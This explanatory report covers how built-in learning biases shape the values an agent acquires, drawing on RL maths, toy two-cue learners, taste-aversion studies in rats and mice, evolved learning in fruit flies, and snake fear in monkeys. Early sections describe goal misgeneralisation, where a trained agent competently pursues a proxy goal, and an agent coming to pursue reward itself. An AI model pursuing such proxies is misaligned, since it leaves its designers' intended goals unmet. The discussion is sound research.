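# How built-in learning biases, and not only rewards, shape the values an agent acquires

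## How one reward can produce different values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward follows some of its actions, and the training procedure makes whatever behaviour came before a high reward more likely. Animal trainers and psychologists use the same principle, with food or a mild shock in place of the number. An agent trained this way often ends up pursuing roughly what earned it reward, but the reward alone does not determine what it pursues. That also depends on how the agent perceives the world, how its learning procedure assigns credit for rewards, and what it had learned beforehand.

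Reward here means the signal that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. An acquired value is something the trained agent steers towards or away from. The evidence for such a value is what the agent chooses when two things that always appeared together in training are put in different places.

The word "value" already has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to mix up. The technical value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, which amounts to

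$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \;\Big|\; S_t = s\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. A chess position one move from checkmate has a high value in this sense although no reward has arrived yet. This kind of value is a forecast, whereas an acquired value is a disposition to go after something. Some training methods adjust the policy directly and never compute a forecast, and the agents they produce still head for some things and avoid others.

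### Why reward leaves the question open

Suppose a rat gets food whenever a lamp lights and a tone sounds, and the two always occur together. A rat that follows the lamp gets the same amount of food as one that follows the tone. More training of the same kind would still reward both habits equally, so the reward alone does not determine which value the rat acquires.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares a true goal, which the designer rewards, with a proxy goal that resembles it. It formally defines a training situation as failing to distinguish the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such situations never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy well. If the agent then pursues the proxy competently in new situations, this is called goal misgeneralisation.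 *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this can happen even when the designer specified the goal correctly.

The reward hypothesis is compatible with one reward producing different values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes it as the claim that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. The hypothesis has known limits, such as requiring that the designer can rank every pair of outcomes. Even where it holds, it concerns what a reward can express and leaves open what a learner trained on that reward will pursue.

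The reward signal also accompanies success in training, so an agent could in principle come to pursue reward itself. People disagree about how often this happens. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts the researcher Alex Turner's view that this requires unusually narrow conditions with the writer Gwern's view that it happens with a broad range of algorithms.

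When several values fit the same reward equally well, a learning bias determines which of them an agent acquires. A learning bias is a tendency to pick up some patterns faster than others that fit the learner's experience equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias more broadly in 1980, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote in their survey of the subject. Learners need a bias, because without one they would have no grounds for choosing one action over another in a new situation. Psychologists speak of prepared learning when an animal inherits the bias. The rats in John Garcia's experiments, for example, linked illness to tastes much more readily than to lights and sounds.

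A bias can sit in three places:

- the architecture, meaning the fixed structure of the learner, including how it receives its inputs;
- the learning rule, meaning the procedure that turns experience and reward into changes in the learner;
- the starting state, meaning whatever the learner already contains when the training under study begins.

An agent's architecture and learning rule are built in. Its starting state is built in if the initial weights are random, but learned if it comes from earlier training. Before calling a trained agent's strong preference built-in, researchers therefore have to rule out that the agent learned it from earlier experience, which is difficult for an adult monkey or a language model.

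### Two cues and one reward

A very small learner is enough to show all three. It sees two cues at once, A with strength 1 and B with strength 0.5, and must predict a reward of 1. It multiplies each strength by a weight and adds up:

$$\text{prediction} = w_A \times 1 + w_B \times 0.5$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy $w_A + 0.5\,w_B = 1$, and each pair predicts the reward perfectly. Weights of 1 and 0 give all the credit to A, and weights of 0 and 2 give it all to B. Weights of 2 and −2 also fit, though a learner with those weights predicts a negative reward from B alone.

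Which pair the learner ends up with depends on how it learns. Gradient descent, the basic learning rule of modern machine learning, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \times (\text{reward} - \text{prediction}) \times (\text{strength of cue } i)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Take $\eta = 0.4$ and start both weights at zero. On the first trial the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the weights move to 0.4 and 0.2. On the second the prediction is 0.5, and the weights move to 0.6 and 0.3. The error halves on every trial and the weights settle at 0.8 and 0.4. Now present the cues separately. A alone yields a prediction of 0.8, and B alone, at its usual strength, yields 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. An agent that heads for the larger prediction goes to A.

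B is half as strong as A but ends up with a quarter of A's value, because a feature's strength affects both how much its weight changes and how much that weight contributes to the prediction. Saliency is the usual name for how quickly a feature gains value for a given learner. For this learner, A is four times as salient as B.

The next case differs only in its starting weights, which are 0 for A and 1 for B. Earlier training would have left these weights if B had appeared alone with a reward of 0.5. The agent's first prediction is now 0.5, which leaves only half of the reward unpredicted. Gradient descent closes this gap by changing the weights in the same proportions as before, adding 0.4 to A's and 0.2 to B's. The weights end at 0.4 and 1.2. On its own, A is now worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.6, so the agent goes to B.

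Or change only the learning rule. Start from zero again, but move both weights by equal steps whatever the strength of the cues. They rise together until both reach two thirds, which makes A worth about 0.67 and B about 0.33. A still wins, by two to one this time. (The equal-step rule is a crude cartoon of Adam, a popular learning rule that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.)

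The architecture can reverse the preference too. Suppose the learner's input channel amplifies B fourfold, to a strength of 2, while nothing outside the learner changes. A step size of 0.4 would now overshoot and the weights would never settle, so we use 0.1 instead. The error then halves on every trial, as before, and gradient descent from zero ends at weights of 0.2 and 0.4.

| What changes | Final weights (A, B) | A alone | B alone |
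|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Starting weights of 0 and 1 | 0.4, 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Equal steps from zero | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B amplified to strength 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The reward is 1 on every trial in every row.

These results are instances of a theorem in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018). When many settings of a linear model fit the data perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting weights. In the example, every update is a multiple of the input (1, 0.5), so the weights move along a straight line that meets the set of perfect solutions at a single point. Gradient descent reaches that point whatever the step size, provided it converges. This isn't true of every learning rule. Gunasekar and colleagues also tested natural gradient descent,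 which rescales each step according to the current weights, on a problem with two weights, inputs of 1 and 2, and a target of 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the amplified case in the table, but they found that different step sizes led to different solutions. Under such a rule, the step size, which most engineers treat as a matter of speed, can also affect how the credit is shared.

Adding trials that present each cue separately removes the ambiguity. If A alone earns a reward of 1 and B alone earns none, the only weights that fit every trial are 1 for A and 0 for B. A learner that corrects its whole error on each trial reaches these weights after one trial of each kind, whatever weights it starts with. With the original cues and a step size of 0.4, the old bias persists for a while. Ten trials of each cue alone raise A's weight from 0.8 to almost exactly 1 but lower B's only from 0.2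 to about 0.07, because a weak cue loses value slowly for the same reason that it gained value slowly.

A few separated trials in a long run of ambiguous ones may not be enough, though. If one trial in a hundred shows a single cue, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 are wrong by 0.2 on that trial and right on the other ninety-nine. The mean squared error is 0.0004, which many engineers would accept. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere counts as good enough. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether a real learner learns it depends on the learner's biases, which the proof deliberately leaves out. In their experiments with simulated mazes, standard training needed distinguishing situations to make up around 10% of the total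 in two tasks and about 1% in a third.

### The same biases in real networks

A two-weight learner proves that these effects are possible but gives little evidence of how large they are in networks people use. Researchers have varied each of the three places separately in larger systems, mostly using labelled examples instead of reward. The reasoning about ambiguous training applies to both, but the effects may differ in size.

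The cleanest evidence on architecture comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). It used artificial classification tasks with two features, and independently varied how well each feature predicted the right answer and how easy it was to extract from the input. Networks relied on the easier feature when both predicted equally well, and if it was easy enough, they relied on it even when it predicted worse. This effect was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. Changing the type of artificial neuron, with the same data and initial weights, also changed the size of the effect.

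That last finding differs from the worked example, in which a linear learner clearly favours the stronger cue, because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues' two features often disagreed within the training set, so the examples contained enough information to determine the right weights, and the linear models came close to finding them. The nonlinear networks still leaned towards the easy feature. A learning bias can therefore outweigh some of the evidence, as well as decide between solutions that fit it equally well.

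Preprocessing an agent's inputs can rule out some values entirely. Hessel and colleagues describe the usual preprocessing of Atari video games for reinforcement learning, which shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels and removes the colour. An agent trained on these frames could not learn to prefer red objects to green ones of the same brightness, whatever the reward. They also count the common practice of clipping rewards to a fixed range as an inductive bias, but it is clearer to call this a change of reward, because the agent is trained on the clipped rewards.

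Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of learning rule affects which weights "get blamed" for an error, and therefore what kind of solution a network reaches. They trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Starting from the same initial weights, a rule called Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact, produced more compact internal representations than two standard rules did and forgot less of the earlier versions. This was a small demonstration in support of a position paper, and it concerns memory more than preference. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) is more relevant to which cues a network comes to rely on. It reports that networks trained with Adam learned a richer set of features than networks trained on the same data with plain stochastic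 gradient descent, which tended to settle on simpler ones.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied the starting state, in a case where the bias is clearly learned. They took versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words, and trained each one to sort sentences into two classes. The training sentences could be sorted by either a grammatical cue or a superficial one. In one task, for example, the main verb ended in "-ing" in exactly those sentences that contained the word "the". The test sentences separated the two cues to show which one each model was using. Only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words showed any regular preference for the grammatical cue, and even that model often used the superficial one. Most of the other models could detect the grammatical features when a task required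 it, but lacked the tendency to use them.

Warstadt and colleagues also measured how much unambiguous evidence each model needed to switch. For the model pretrained on a billion words, replacing between 0.1% and 0.3% of the final training sentences with unambiguous ones was enough. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the model pretrained on a million words never fully switched. All the models had the same kind of final training task, so the difference came from their pretraining.

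### How language models are trained in stages

Language models have an unusually long training history. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation trains it to favour responses that people, or a model standing in for them, judged better than others. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a reward makes similar ones more or less likely. The reward may come from human feedback or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes for mathematics and code, from checking whether the answer is correct. The last two categories overlap, since reinforcement learning from human feedback also optimises for preferences.

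Each stage of training starts from the model that the previous stage produced, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a recent family of open models. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a network that has already been trained on trillions of words and, usually, many examples of how to respond. This limits the effect of the reward, which "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. The stages and their order also vary. The same guide reports that developers of reasoning models often skip preference optimisation, and the K2-Horizon developers returned to supervised fine-tuning late in the process to repair remaining gaps. To determine which stage gave a language model a particular preference, a researcher needs copies of the model from before and after that stage.

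## Rats that link taste with illness, and flies bred to learn some cues faster

In the early 1950s John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. He noticed that irradiated rats refused water from plastic bottles but still drank it from glass ones. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), Garcia guessed that the plastic gave the water a taste, which the rats linked with being ill. To test this, he gave rats a sweet saccharin solution during the radiation. After a single pairing, they avoided saccharin for over a month. Yet the rats seldom avoided the compartment where the radiation had made them ill, and those that did learned more slowly.

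This did not fit the learning theory of the day. *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski's history of how psychologists received Garcia's work, lists three principles that the theory took for granted: a cue and its consequence must come close together in time, the animal needs repeated pairings, and all the cues it can perceive work equally well. Garcia's rats needed only one pairing and learned much more about a taste than about a place.

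Tastes might just be stronger cues than places for a rat, though, whatever happens next. Ruling this out took a second kind of outcome.

### Water that was tasty, bright and noisy

In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment that compared illness with electric shock. Thirsty rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and their licks also set off a flashing light and a clicker. Licking produced all three cues, so the way the rats encountered them could not explain a difference in what they learned. Garcia and Koelling made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, and gave others a shock to the feet. Both outcomes act as negative rewards. After several pairings, they tested the sweet taste and the combined light and noise separately.

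The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water much more than the bright, noisy water. The shocked rats did the reverse.

In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) explains that this crossed pattern can't be the result of one cue or outcome simply being stronger. If taste were the stronger cue, both groups would have avoided it more than the other cue. If illness were the stronger outcome, it would have made both cues more aversive than shock did. The pattern is also symmetrical, so it is evidence of a bias in learning what to fear as much as in learning what not to eat. Garcia (1981) described repeating the experiment with hungry rats, using the size and taste of food pellets as cues. The rats learned to avoid a pellet size after shock and a taste after illness.

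Garcia, Koelling and Frank Ervin also showed in 1966 that rats can link a taste with illness that comes much later. Rats that drank saccharin learned to avoid it even when they received an injection of apomorphine, a drug that made them ill, 75 minutes after the drink. Experiments that paired lights or sounds with food or shock had suggested that animals learn almost nothing if the delay is longer than a few seconds. Ouellette (1976), a thesis that reviews the early follow-up work, reports significant aversions at delays of up to two hours and a gradual weakening as the delay grows towards 24 hours. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours in any other situation.

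Species differ in which cues they link with illness. Bobwhite quail, like rats, learn in one trial to avoid flavoured water if a drug makes them ill half an hour after they drink it. Unlike rats, they also learn to avoid unflavoured water darkened with vegetable dye, and the colour matters more to them than the taste.

### Why one saliency per cue is not enough

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that became the standard description of how animals share out credit among cues:

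$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly cue $i$ leads the animal to expect the outcome, $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the greatest expectation the outcome can support. The sum runs over all the cues present, so a cue gains little if the others already predict the outcome. The two-weight learner described earlier follows this rule. Its $\beta$ is the step size, its $\lambda$ is the reward, and its $\alpha$ is the square of a cue's strength, which is 1 for cue A and 0.25 for cue B.

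Now apply the rule to the tasty, bright and noisy water, treating the light and noise as a single cue. On any given trial, $\beta$ and the bracket are the same for both cues. Each trial therefore raises their strengths in the proportion $\alpha_{\text{taste}} : \alpha_{\text{light}}$. If both start at zero, they stay in that proportion however long the training lasts:

$$\frac{V_{\text{taste}}}{V_{\text{light}}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{taste}}}{\alpha_{\text{light}}}$$

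Only $\beta$ and $\lambda$ can differ between illness and shock, and neither appears in this ratio. The ill rats avoided the taste more than the light and noise, which requires $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ to be larger than $\alpha_{\text{light}}$. The shocked rats did the reverse, which requires $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ to be smaller, so no pair of $\alpha$ values fits both groups.

The simplest fix replaces the product $\alpha_i\beta$ with a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome. In the table below, $\lambda$ is 1 and training continues until the rat fully expects the outcome. In the first row, taste is three times as salient as the light. In the second, the rate is 0.38 for taste with illness and for light with shock, and 0.02 for the other two pairs.

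| Learning rate | Taste, after illness | Light, after illness | Taste, after shock | Light, after shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue term times outcome term | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate rate for each pair | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Drinking is a crude measure of expectation, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related, but the argument assumes only that a rat drinks less when it expects something worse. Under the original rule, the outcome that produced more expectation overall would have done so for both cues. In the experiment, illness had the larger effect on the rats' response to the taste, while shock had the larger effect on their response to the light and noise.

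Saliency therefore can't be a single number for each feature and learner. Taste is highly salient to a rat that becomes ill and barely salient to one that receives a shock, so describing the rat's bias takes a table of learning rates, one for each pairing of cue and outcome. The table does not explain where those rates come from.

Another possible repair leaves the learning rates unchanged and puts the bias in the animal's starting state. Rescorla suggested in 1988 that an animal may come to the experiment with certain associations already in place. But an existing aversion to saccharin should show up before any illness, and later experimenters measured aversions by comparison with rats that had received only harmless saline. A connection that has no effect until the first illness would be much harder to distinguish from a fast learning rate.

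### Missing controls and rival explanations

*Science* and the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* both rejected the two 1966 papers before the little-known *Psychonomic Science* published them. Some of the resistance was theoretical. Gradowski quotes a researcher who had studied delayed rewards for years and called the findings "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock". Critics also complained about the controls, with better reason, because Garcia and Koelling had no group that was exposed to the cues without the outcomes. They therefore could not say how much the rats would have avoided each cue anyway.

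In 1976 Rescorla and Peter Holland developed this complaint into a specific alternative explanation. Illness might make a rat temporarily wary of tastes, and shock might make it wary of lights and sounds, without the rat connecting any cue with any outcome. Domjan and Van Miller found that rats that had just received a shock did avoid an unfamiliar light or noise but not an unfamiliar taste, and that ill rats did the opposite. But the effects were brief. A shock given five minutes before the test had no effect, and neither did lithium given six hours before it.

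Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which this wariness could not produce the crossed result. Each rat had one trial with one cue, either a light or saccharin, followed by lithium, shock or saline. The next day, the rats that had received a shock got lithium, and those that had received lithium got a shock. Both groups had then experienced both outcomes and differed only in which one had followed the cue. After three days to get used to the experimental box again, the rats could drink from a spout that produced their cue or one that gave plain water. They almost completely avoided the light that had come before shock and the saccharin that had come before illness. Miller and Domjan found no sign of learning for the other two pairings.

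Miller also found the pattern using measures other than how much a rat drank. Rats that had been shocked after a noise froze when they heard it again. When an experimenter put saccharin in the mouths of rats that had been ill after tasting it, the rats gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins.

These controls make the effect hard to doubt, but few laboratories have tested it with the complete design, which uses two kinds of cue and two kinds of outcome. Domjan counts about three thousand published reports on taste aversion but fewer than a dozen on the complete design, five of them by Domjan and colleagues.

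Another possible explanation is that adult rats learned the bias from experience. Every meal pairs tastes with feelings in the gut, while sights and sounds go together with events at the skin. A rat with no inherited preference might learn these patterns and apply them in the laboratory. Rearing rats without these patterns would be very difficult, so Domjan and colleagues tested rats with very little experience of eating.

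The first subjects were five-day-old rats whose eyes and ears were still closed, so the experimenters could not use lights and clicks as cues. Instead, they placed each pup on smooth cardboard and ran saccharin into its mouth. They then gave some pups a shock and others an injection of lithium, which made them ill. To test for an aversion to the taste, they measured how much saccharin the pups swallowed. To test for an aversion to the texture, they placed each pup in the middle of a chamber floored with cardboard on one side and towelling on the other, and timed how long it spent on each. The ill pups developed an aversion to saccharin but not to cardboard, and the shocked pups developed an aversion to cardboard but not to saccharin. One-day-old pups gave similar results. Anyone who thinks the bias is learned would have to argue that the pups learned it in the womb, and Domjan considers a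 genetic basis more plausible.

Another possible explanation is that rats link events with similar time courses. A taste lingers and nausea builds up slowly, while a flash and a shock both start and stop abruptly. The experiments on newborns are weaker evidence against this idea, because the illness was still gradual and the shock still sudden. However, the pups felt the cardboard for as long as they lay there, and they still linked this lasting cue with shock and not with illness, which does count against the idea. A proper test would have to match the time courses of the two cues, and also those of the two outcomes.

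The position of the cues explains part of the effect. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, tested a proposal that animals more readily associate illness with cues in the food itself. Their rats formed stronger aversions to the look of the food than to the look of the food bin or the feeding chamber. Rats can therefore connect sights with illness, and experiments that use a lamp near the spout probably exaggerate the difference between the senses. But position cannot explain all of it, because rats, unlike quail, failed to associate the dye with illness even though it was in the water itself.

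The newborns also showed that learning over long delays is a separate ability from selectively linking cues with outcomes. One-day-old pups already linked taste with illness and texture with shock, but they learned to avoid saccharin only if the lithium injection came immediately. A 30-minute delay was too long. Selectivity therefore can't be enough to explain how adult rats connect a taste with illness hours later. It may help, since one theory held that adults can do this because nothing else they encounter in between is a likely cause. Domjan and colleagues found that the ability to learn over long delays develops at the same pace as other forms of short-term memory.

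### How the brain connects a meal with later illness

When a rat falls ill hours after eating, it has to link the illness to the taste, even though it has seen, heard and smelled many other things since. This is a credit assignment problem. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) traced how mice solve it.

The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and received lithium chloride 30 minutes later. The flavour was new to some of them, while others had drunk it on each of the four previous days with no ill effects. Two days after the illness, the mice new to the flavour avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water. Because both groups had the same drink and the same illness, the researchers could compare them to look for brain activity that accompanies learning.

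They first mapped activity across the whole brain by measuring a protein that recently active neurons make. A group of regions in the amygdala, a structure long known for its role in emotional learning, responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at every stage: when the mice drank, when they fell ill, and when they tasted the flavour again days later. This made the amygdala a likely place for signals about flavour and illness to converge.

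Illness signals reach the central amygdala directly from a set of brainstem neurons that become active when the gut is upset. These are called CGRP neurons, after a molecule they produce. Zimmerman and colleagues used light to switch them on half an hour after a mouse had drunk a new flavour. The mouse learned to avoid the flavour although nothing had made it ill. Silencing the neurons' connections to the central amygdala during a real illness weakened the learning but did not eliminate it, so other routes also contribute.

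The central amygdala could link a flavour to a later illness in at least three ways. The neurons that responded to the flavour might stay active until the illness arrives, the illness might reactivate them, or it might activate different neurons that later become part of the memory. To find out, the researchers recorded from the same individual neurons during drinking, illness and recall. The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, while water activated 11%. Nearly all of the neurons that responded to the flavour became inactive once the drinking stopped. When the CGRP neurons fired half an hour later, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, but those that had responded to water hardly did. The neurons that the illness signal reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mouse next tasted it. Destroying the CGRP neurons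 removed this selective reactivation and impaired the learning.

So the flavour leaves some kind of mark on the neurons that responded to it, and the illness signal then acts on the marked neurons. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that an enzyme called protein kinase A starts the process. Its activity in the central amygdala rose after a new flavour and barely changed after a familiar one. The rise lasted only tens of seconds, so its later effects on the neurons would have to maintain the mark through the half hour. This part is still a hypothesis, and it is also unclear how precisely the illness becomes linked to one recent flavour among several. *Gene Network Analysis in Amygdala following Taste Aversion Learning in Rats* notes that studies in which researchers damaged the central amygdala have produced conflicting results on whether it is needed at all.

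Zimmerman and colleagues call the tendency of illness to reactivate recent flavours a "built-in prior". In this report's terms, it is a bias in the architecture, because the signal for illness directly reaches neurons that represent flavours. The experiments explain how illness becomes linked to a recent flavour, but they did not compare flavours with lights or illness with shock, so they provide a mechanism for only half of Garcia and Koelling's result.

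The advantage of new flavours, by contrast, depends on the mouse's own past. Four safe drinks were enough to keep the mouse from linking the grape flavour with illness, much as earlier training on cue B limited learning about cue A in the two-weight learner. Doctors can use the same effect in people. Children often go off the foods they ate shortly before chemotherapy. American Scientist describes how Ilene Bernstein and colleagues gave children an unusual ice cream before treatment. The children tended to go off the ice cream, and their ordinary diet was less affected.

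### Evolving a bias in fruit flies

Garcia and Koelling suggested that natural selection had produced the link between taste and illness, because the tongue samples whatever is about to enter the body. Their explanation is reasonable, but nobody had observed such selection happening. In a University of Missouri–St. Louis article (UMSL, 2014), the biologist Aimee Dunlap called earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". She and David Stephens set out to produce prepared learning in fruit flies.

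Each fly chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and smell. The flies had earlier tasted quinine, a bitter chemical, at one type of site, and eggs laid at the wrong type of site did not survive. The experimenters controlled how well each cue predicted which site was wrong. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a bat biologist's blog post, describes the four environments they used. In the first, colour was always correct and smell was half as reliable. The reverse was true in the second. Both cues were reliable in the third, and neither was in the fourth. Ten populations of flies evolved in each environment for 40 generations.

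Stephens stresses in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a university press release, that the experimenters set up the environments and waited to see what selection would favour. They did not pick out good learners and breed from them.

After 40 generations, the researchers tested how readily the flies learned each association. Flies whose ancestors had lived where only smell was reliable had become more sensitive to pairings of quinine with a smell and less sensitive to pairings with a colour. Where only colour had been reliable, the flies learned better about colour than about smell. The punishment was quinine in every line, so the lines differed because selection had changed what a fly learned easily within its lifetime.

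A small calculation shows why selection would do this. Suppose flies choose between two sites, and a reliable cue is always right while an unreliable one is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Some flies learn only about colour, some only about smell, and some weigh both equally and choose at random when the two disagree. The table gives each kind of fly's share of correct choices.

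| Reliable cue | Learns colour only | Learns smell only | Equal credit to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smell | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first environment, a fly that learns only about colour leaves a third more surviving eggs than one that gives equal credit to both cues. If offspring always inherited their parent's way of learning and nothing else affected survival, flies with the colour bias would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in 16 generations, and to more than 99% in 40. Real flies mate and many genes affect their learning, so this is only a rough guide to how fast the bias would spread. In the last two environments, neither bias has any advantage.

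How often the situation arises also matters. If flies faced this choice in only one generation out of ten, the same change would take about ten times as long. In *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2016) name reliability and frequency as the two factors that determine when prepared learning should evolve.

If green sites were bad in every generation, selection could produce flies that avoid green from birth and have no need to learn. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation in which Dunlap first reported this work, describes a separate experiment that varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best choice was. After 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved. Prepared learning should therefore evolve where the right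 choice keeps changing but the kind of cue that reveals it stays the same. For example, poisonous foods may taste different from one place to the next, while taste remains a good way to recognise them.

Unlike Garcia and Koelling's rat experiment, the fly experiment used only one outcome, quinine, so selection may have made smells more salient to the flies in general, without creating a special connection between smells and quinine. A larger $\alpha$ for smell in the Rescorla-Wagner rule would be enough to explain the result. Testing the same flies with a different outcome, such as sugar, would separate the two possibilities. Stephens also says that what changed in the flies' nervous systems is unknown. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* discusses the possibility that evolution adjusts how fast a general learning mechanism strengthens or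 weakens particular associations, without needing to build a new mechanism for each. Even so, psychologists and philosophers have extended the idea of inherited biases to humans, including in Martin Seligman's theory that people are prepared to acquire certain phobias and in arguments about the origin of human values.

Wild bats give some idea of how large such differences can become when the reward is food. A bat that feeds on nectar should easily learn places, because flowers stay put, while one that hunts insects, which move around, should easily learn what its prey looks or sounds like. *“Prepared learning” in bats* collects experiments that fit this prediction, although their methods differed and adult bats may have learned some of their preferences while foraging.

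The nectar-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* can learn the location of food in a single trial. If someone moves a feeder a few feet along a wall, these bats first hover where it used to hang. But when one of two very different shapes always gave food and the experimenters kept swapping their positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time, because they kept returning to the side where they had last found food.

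A Natterer's bat, which eats insects, did almost the opposite after it fell into a round bowl of mealworms. The biologist Björn Siemers later offered it a choice between the same bowl, now empty, and an unfamiliar square bowl holding about 250 live mealworms, which rustled loudly enough for a person to hear. Siemers swapped the bowls' positions halfway through. The bat attacked the empty round bowl 20 times and the full square one twice.

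## Fear of snakes in monkeys and people

Phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are common, while phobias of knives and electrical outlets are rare. Yet a person today is probably at least as likely to have a bad experience with a knife as with a snake. Martin Seligman proposed, in a 1970 paper and in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, reprinted in 2016), that ancestors who quickly learned to fear the dangers around them survived more often and passed on that readiness to learn. Guns and outlets are too recent to have had the same effect.

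Seligman claimed that people learn prepared fears in very few trials, often just one. He also claimed that these fears resist extinction, meaning that they fade slowly once the feared object no longer predicts anything bad, and that they resist reasoning, so telling someone the danger has passed does little to reduce the fear.

Each claim could be true without the others, and the first two are in tension under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, where a more salient cue both gains and loses strength faster. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 reaches half of full fear on the first trial, but keeps only 3% of a fully learned fear after five harmless encounters. With a rate of 0.1, it reaches a tenth of full fear on the first trial and keeps 59% after five harmless encounters. If people learn to fear snakes quickly and lose the fear slowly, a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

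### Monkeys that watched edited videos

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are intensely afraid of snakes, but those raised in laboratories usually are not. Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues suspected that wild monkeys learn this fear by watching others, since few would survive a cobra bite. In the mid-1980s they let laboratory-reared monkeys watch a wild-reared monkey react to snakes. Most of the observers became nearly as frightened as the monkeys they had watched. Öhman and Mineka report in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001) that eight minutes of watching was enough for the full effect, and that the fear was just as strong three months later.

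These monkeys might have learned to fear anything that frightened another monkey. A live demonstration could not settle this, because the model monkeys, the ones being watched, do not normally panic at flowers, and observers learn more fear from a model that shows more of it. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used edited video instead. They filmed two models reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake in the footage with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Both versions showed the same monkey making the same grimaces and retreats.

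Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either the snake version or the flower version. Over three to four weeks, each saw 144 one-minute scenes of fear, mixed with short scenes in which the model calmly reached over a wooden block. Before and after training, the experimenters placed toy snakes or flowers between the monkey and a treat, timed how long the monkey took to reach for the food, and counted signs of distress. At first, both groups reached quickly. After training, the snake group hesitated much longer over a toy snake and showed more distress, while the flower group still reached over flowers as readily as over a block of wood.

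An earlier experiment had produced the same pattern with more complicated videos, in which the model feared one object and stayed calm with the other. Few of the 13 monkeys that saw a model fear flowers showed any fear of flowers afterwards, and two came to fear snakes instead. Cook and Mineka used the simpler videos partly to check that the complicated ones had not just confused the monkeys. They then returned to the complicated design with 20 new monkeys, using a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit as the objects. The monkeys that saw a model fear the crocodile learned to fear it, while those that saw a model fear the rabbit came to fear neither toy.

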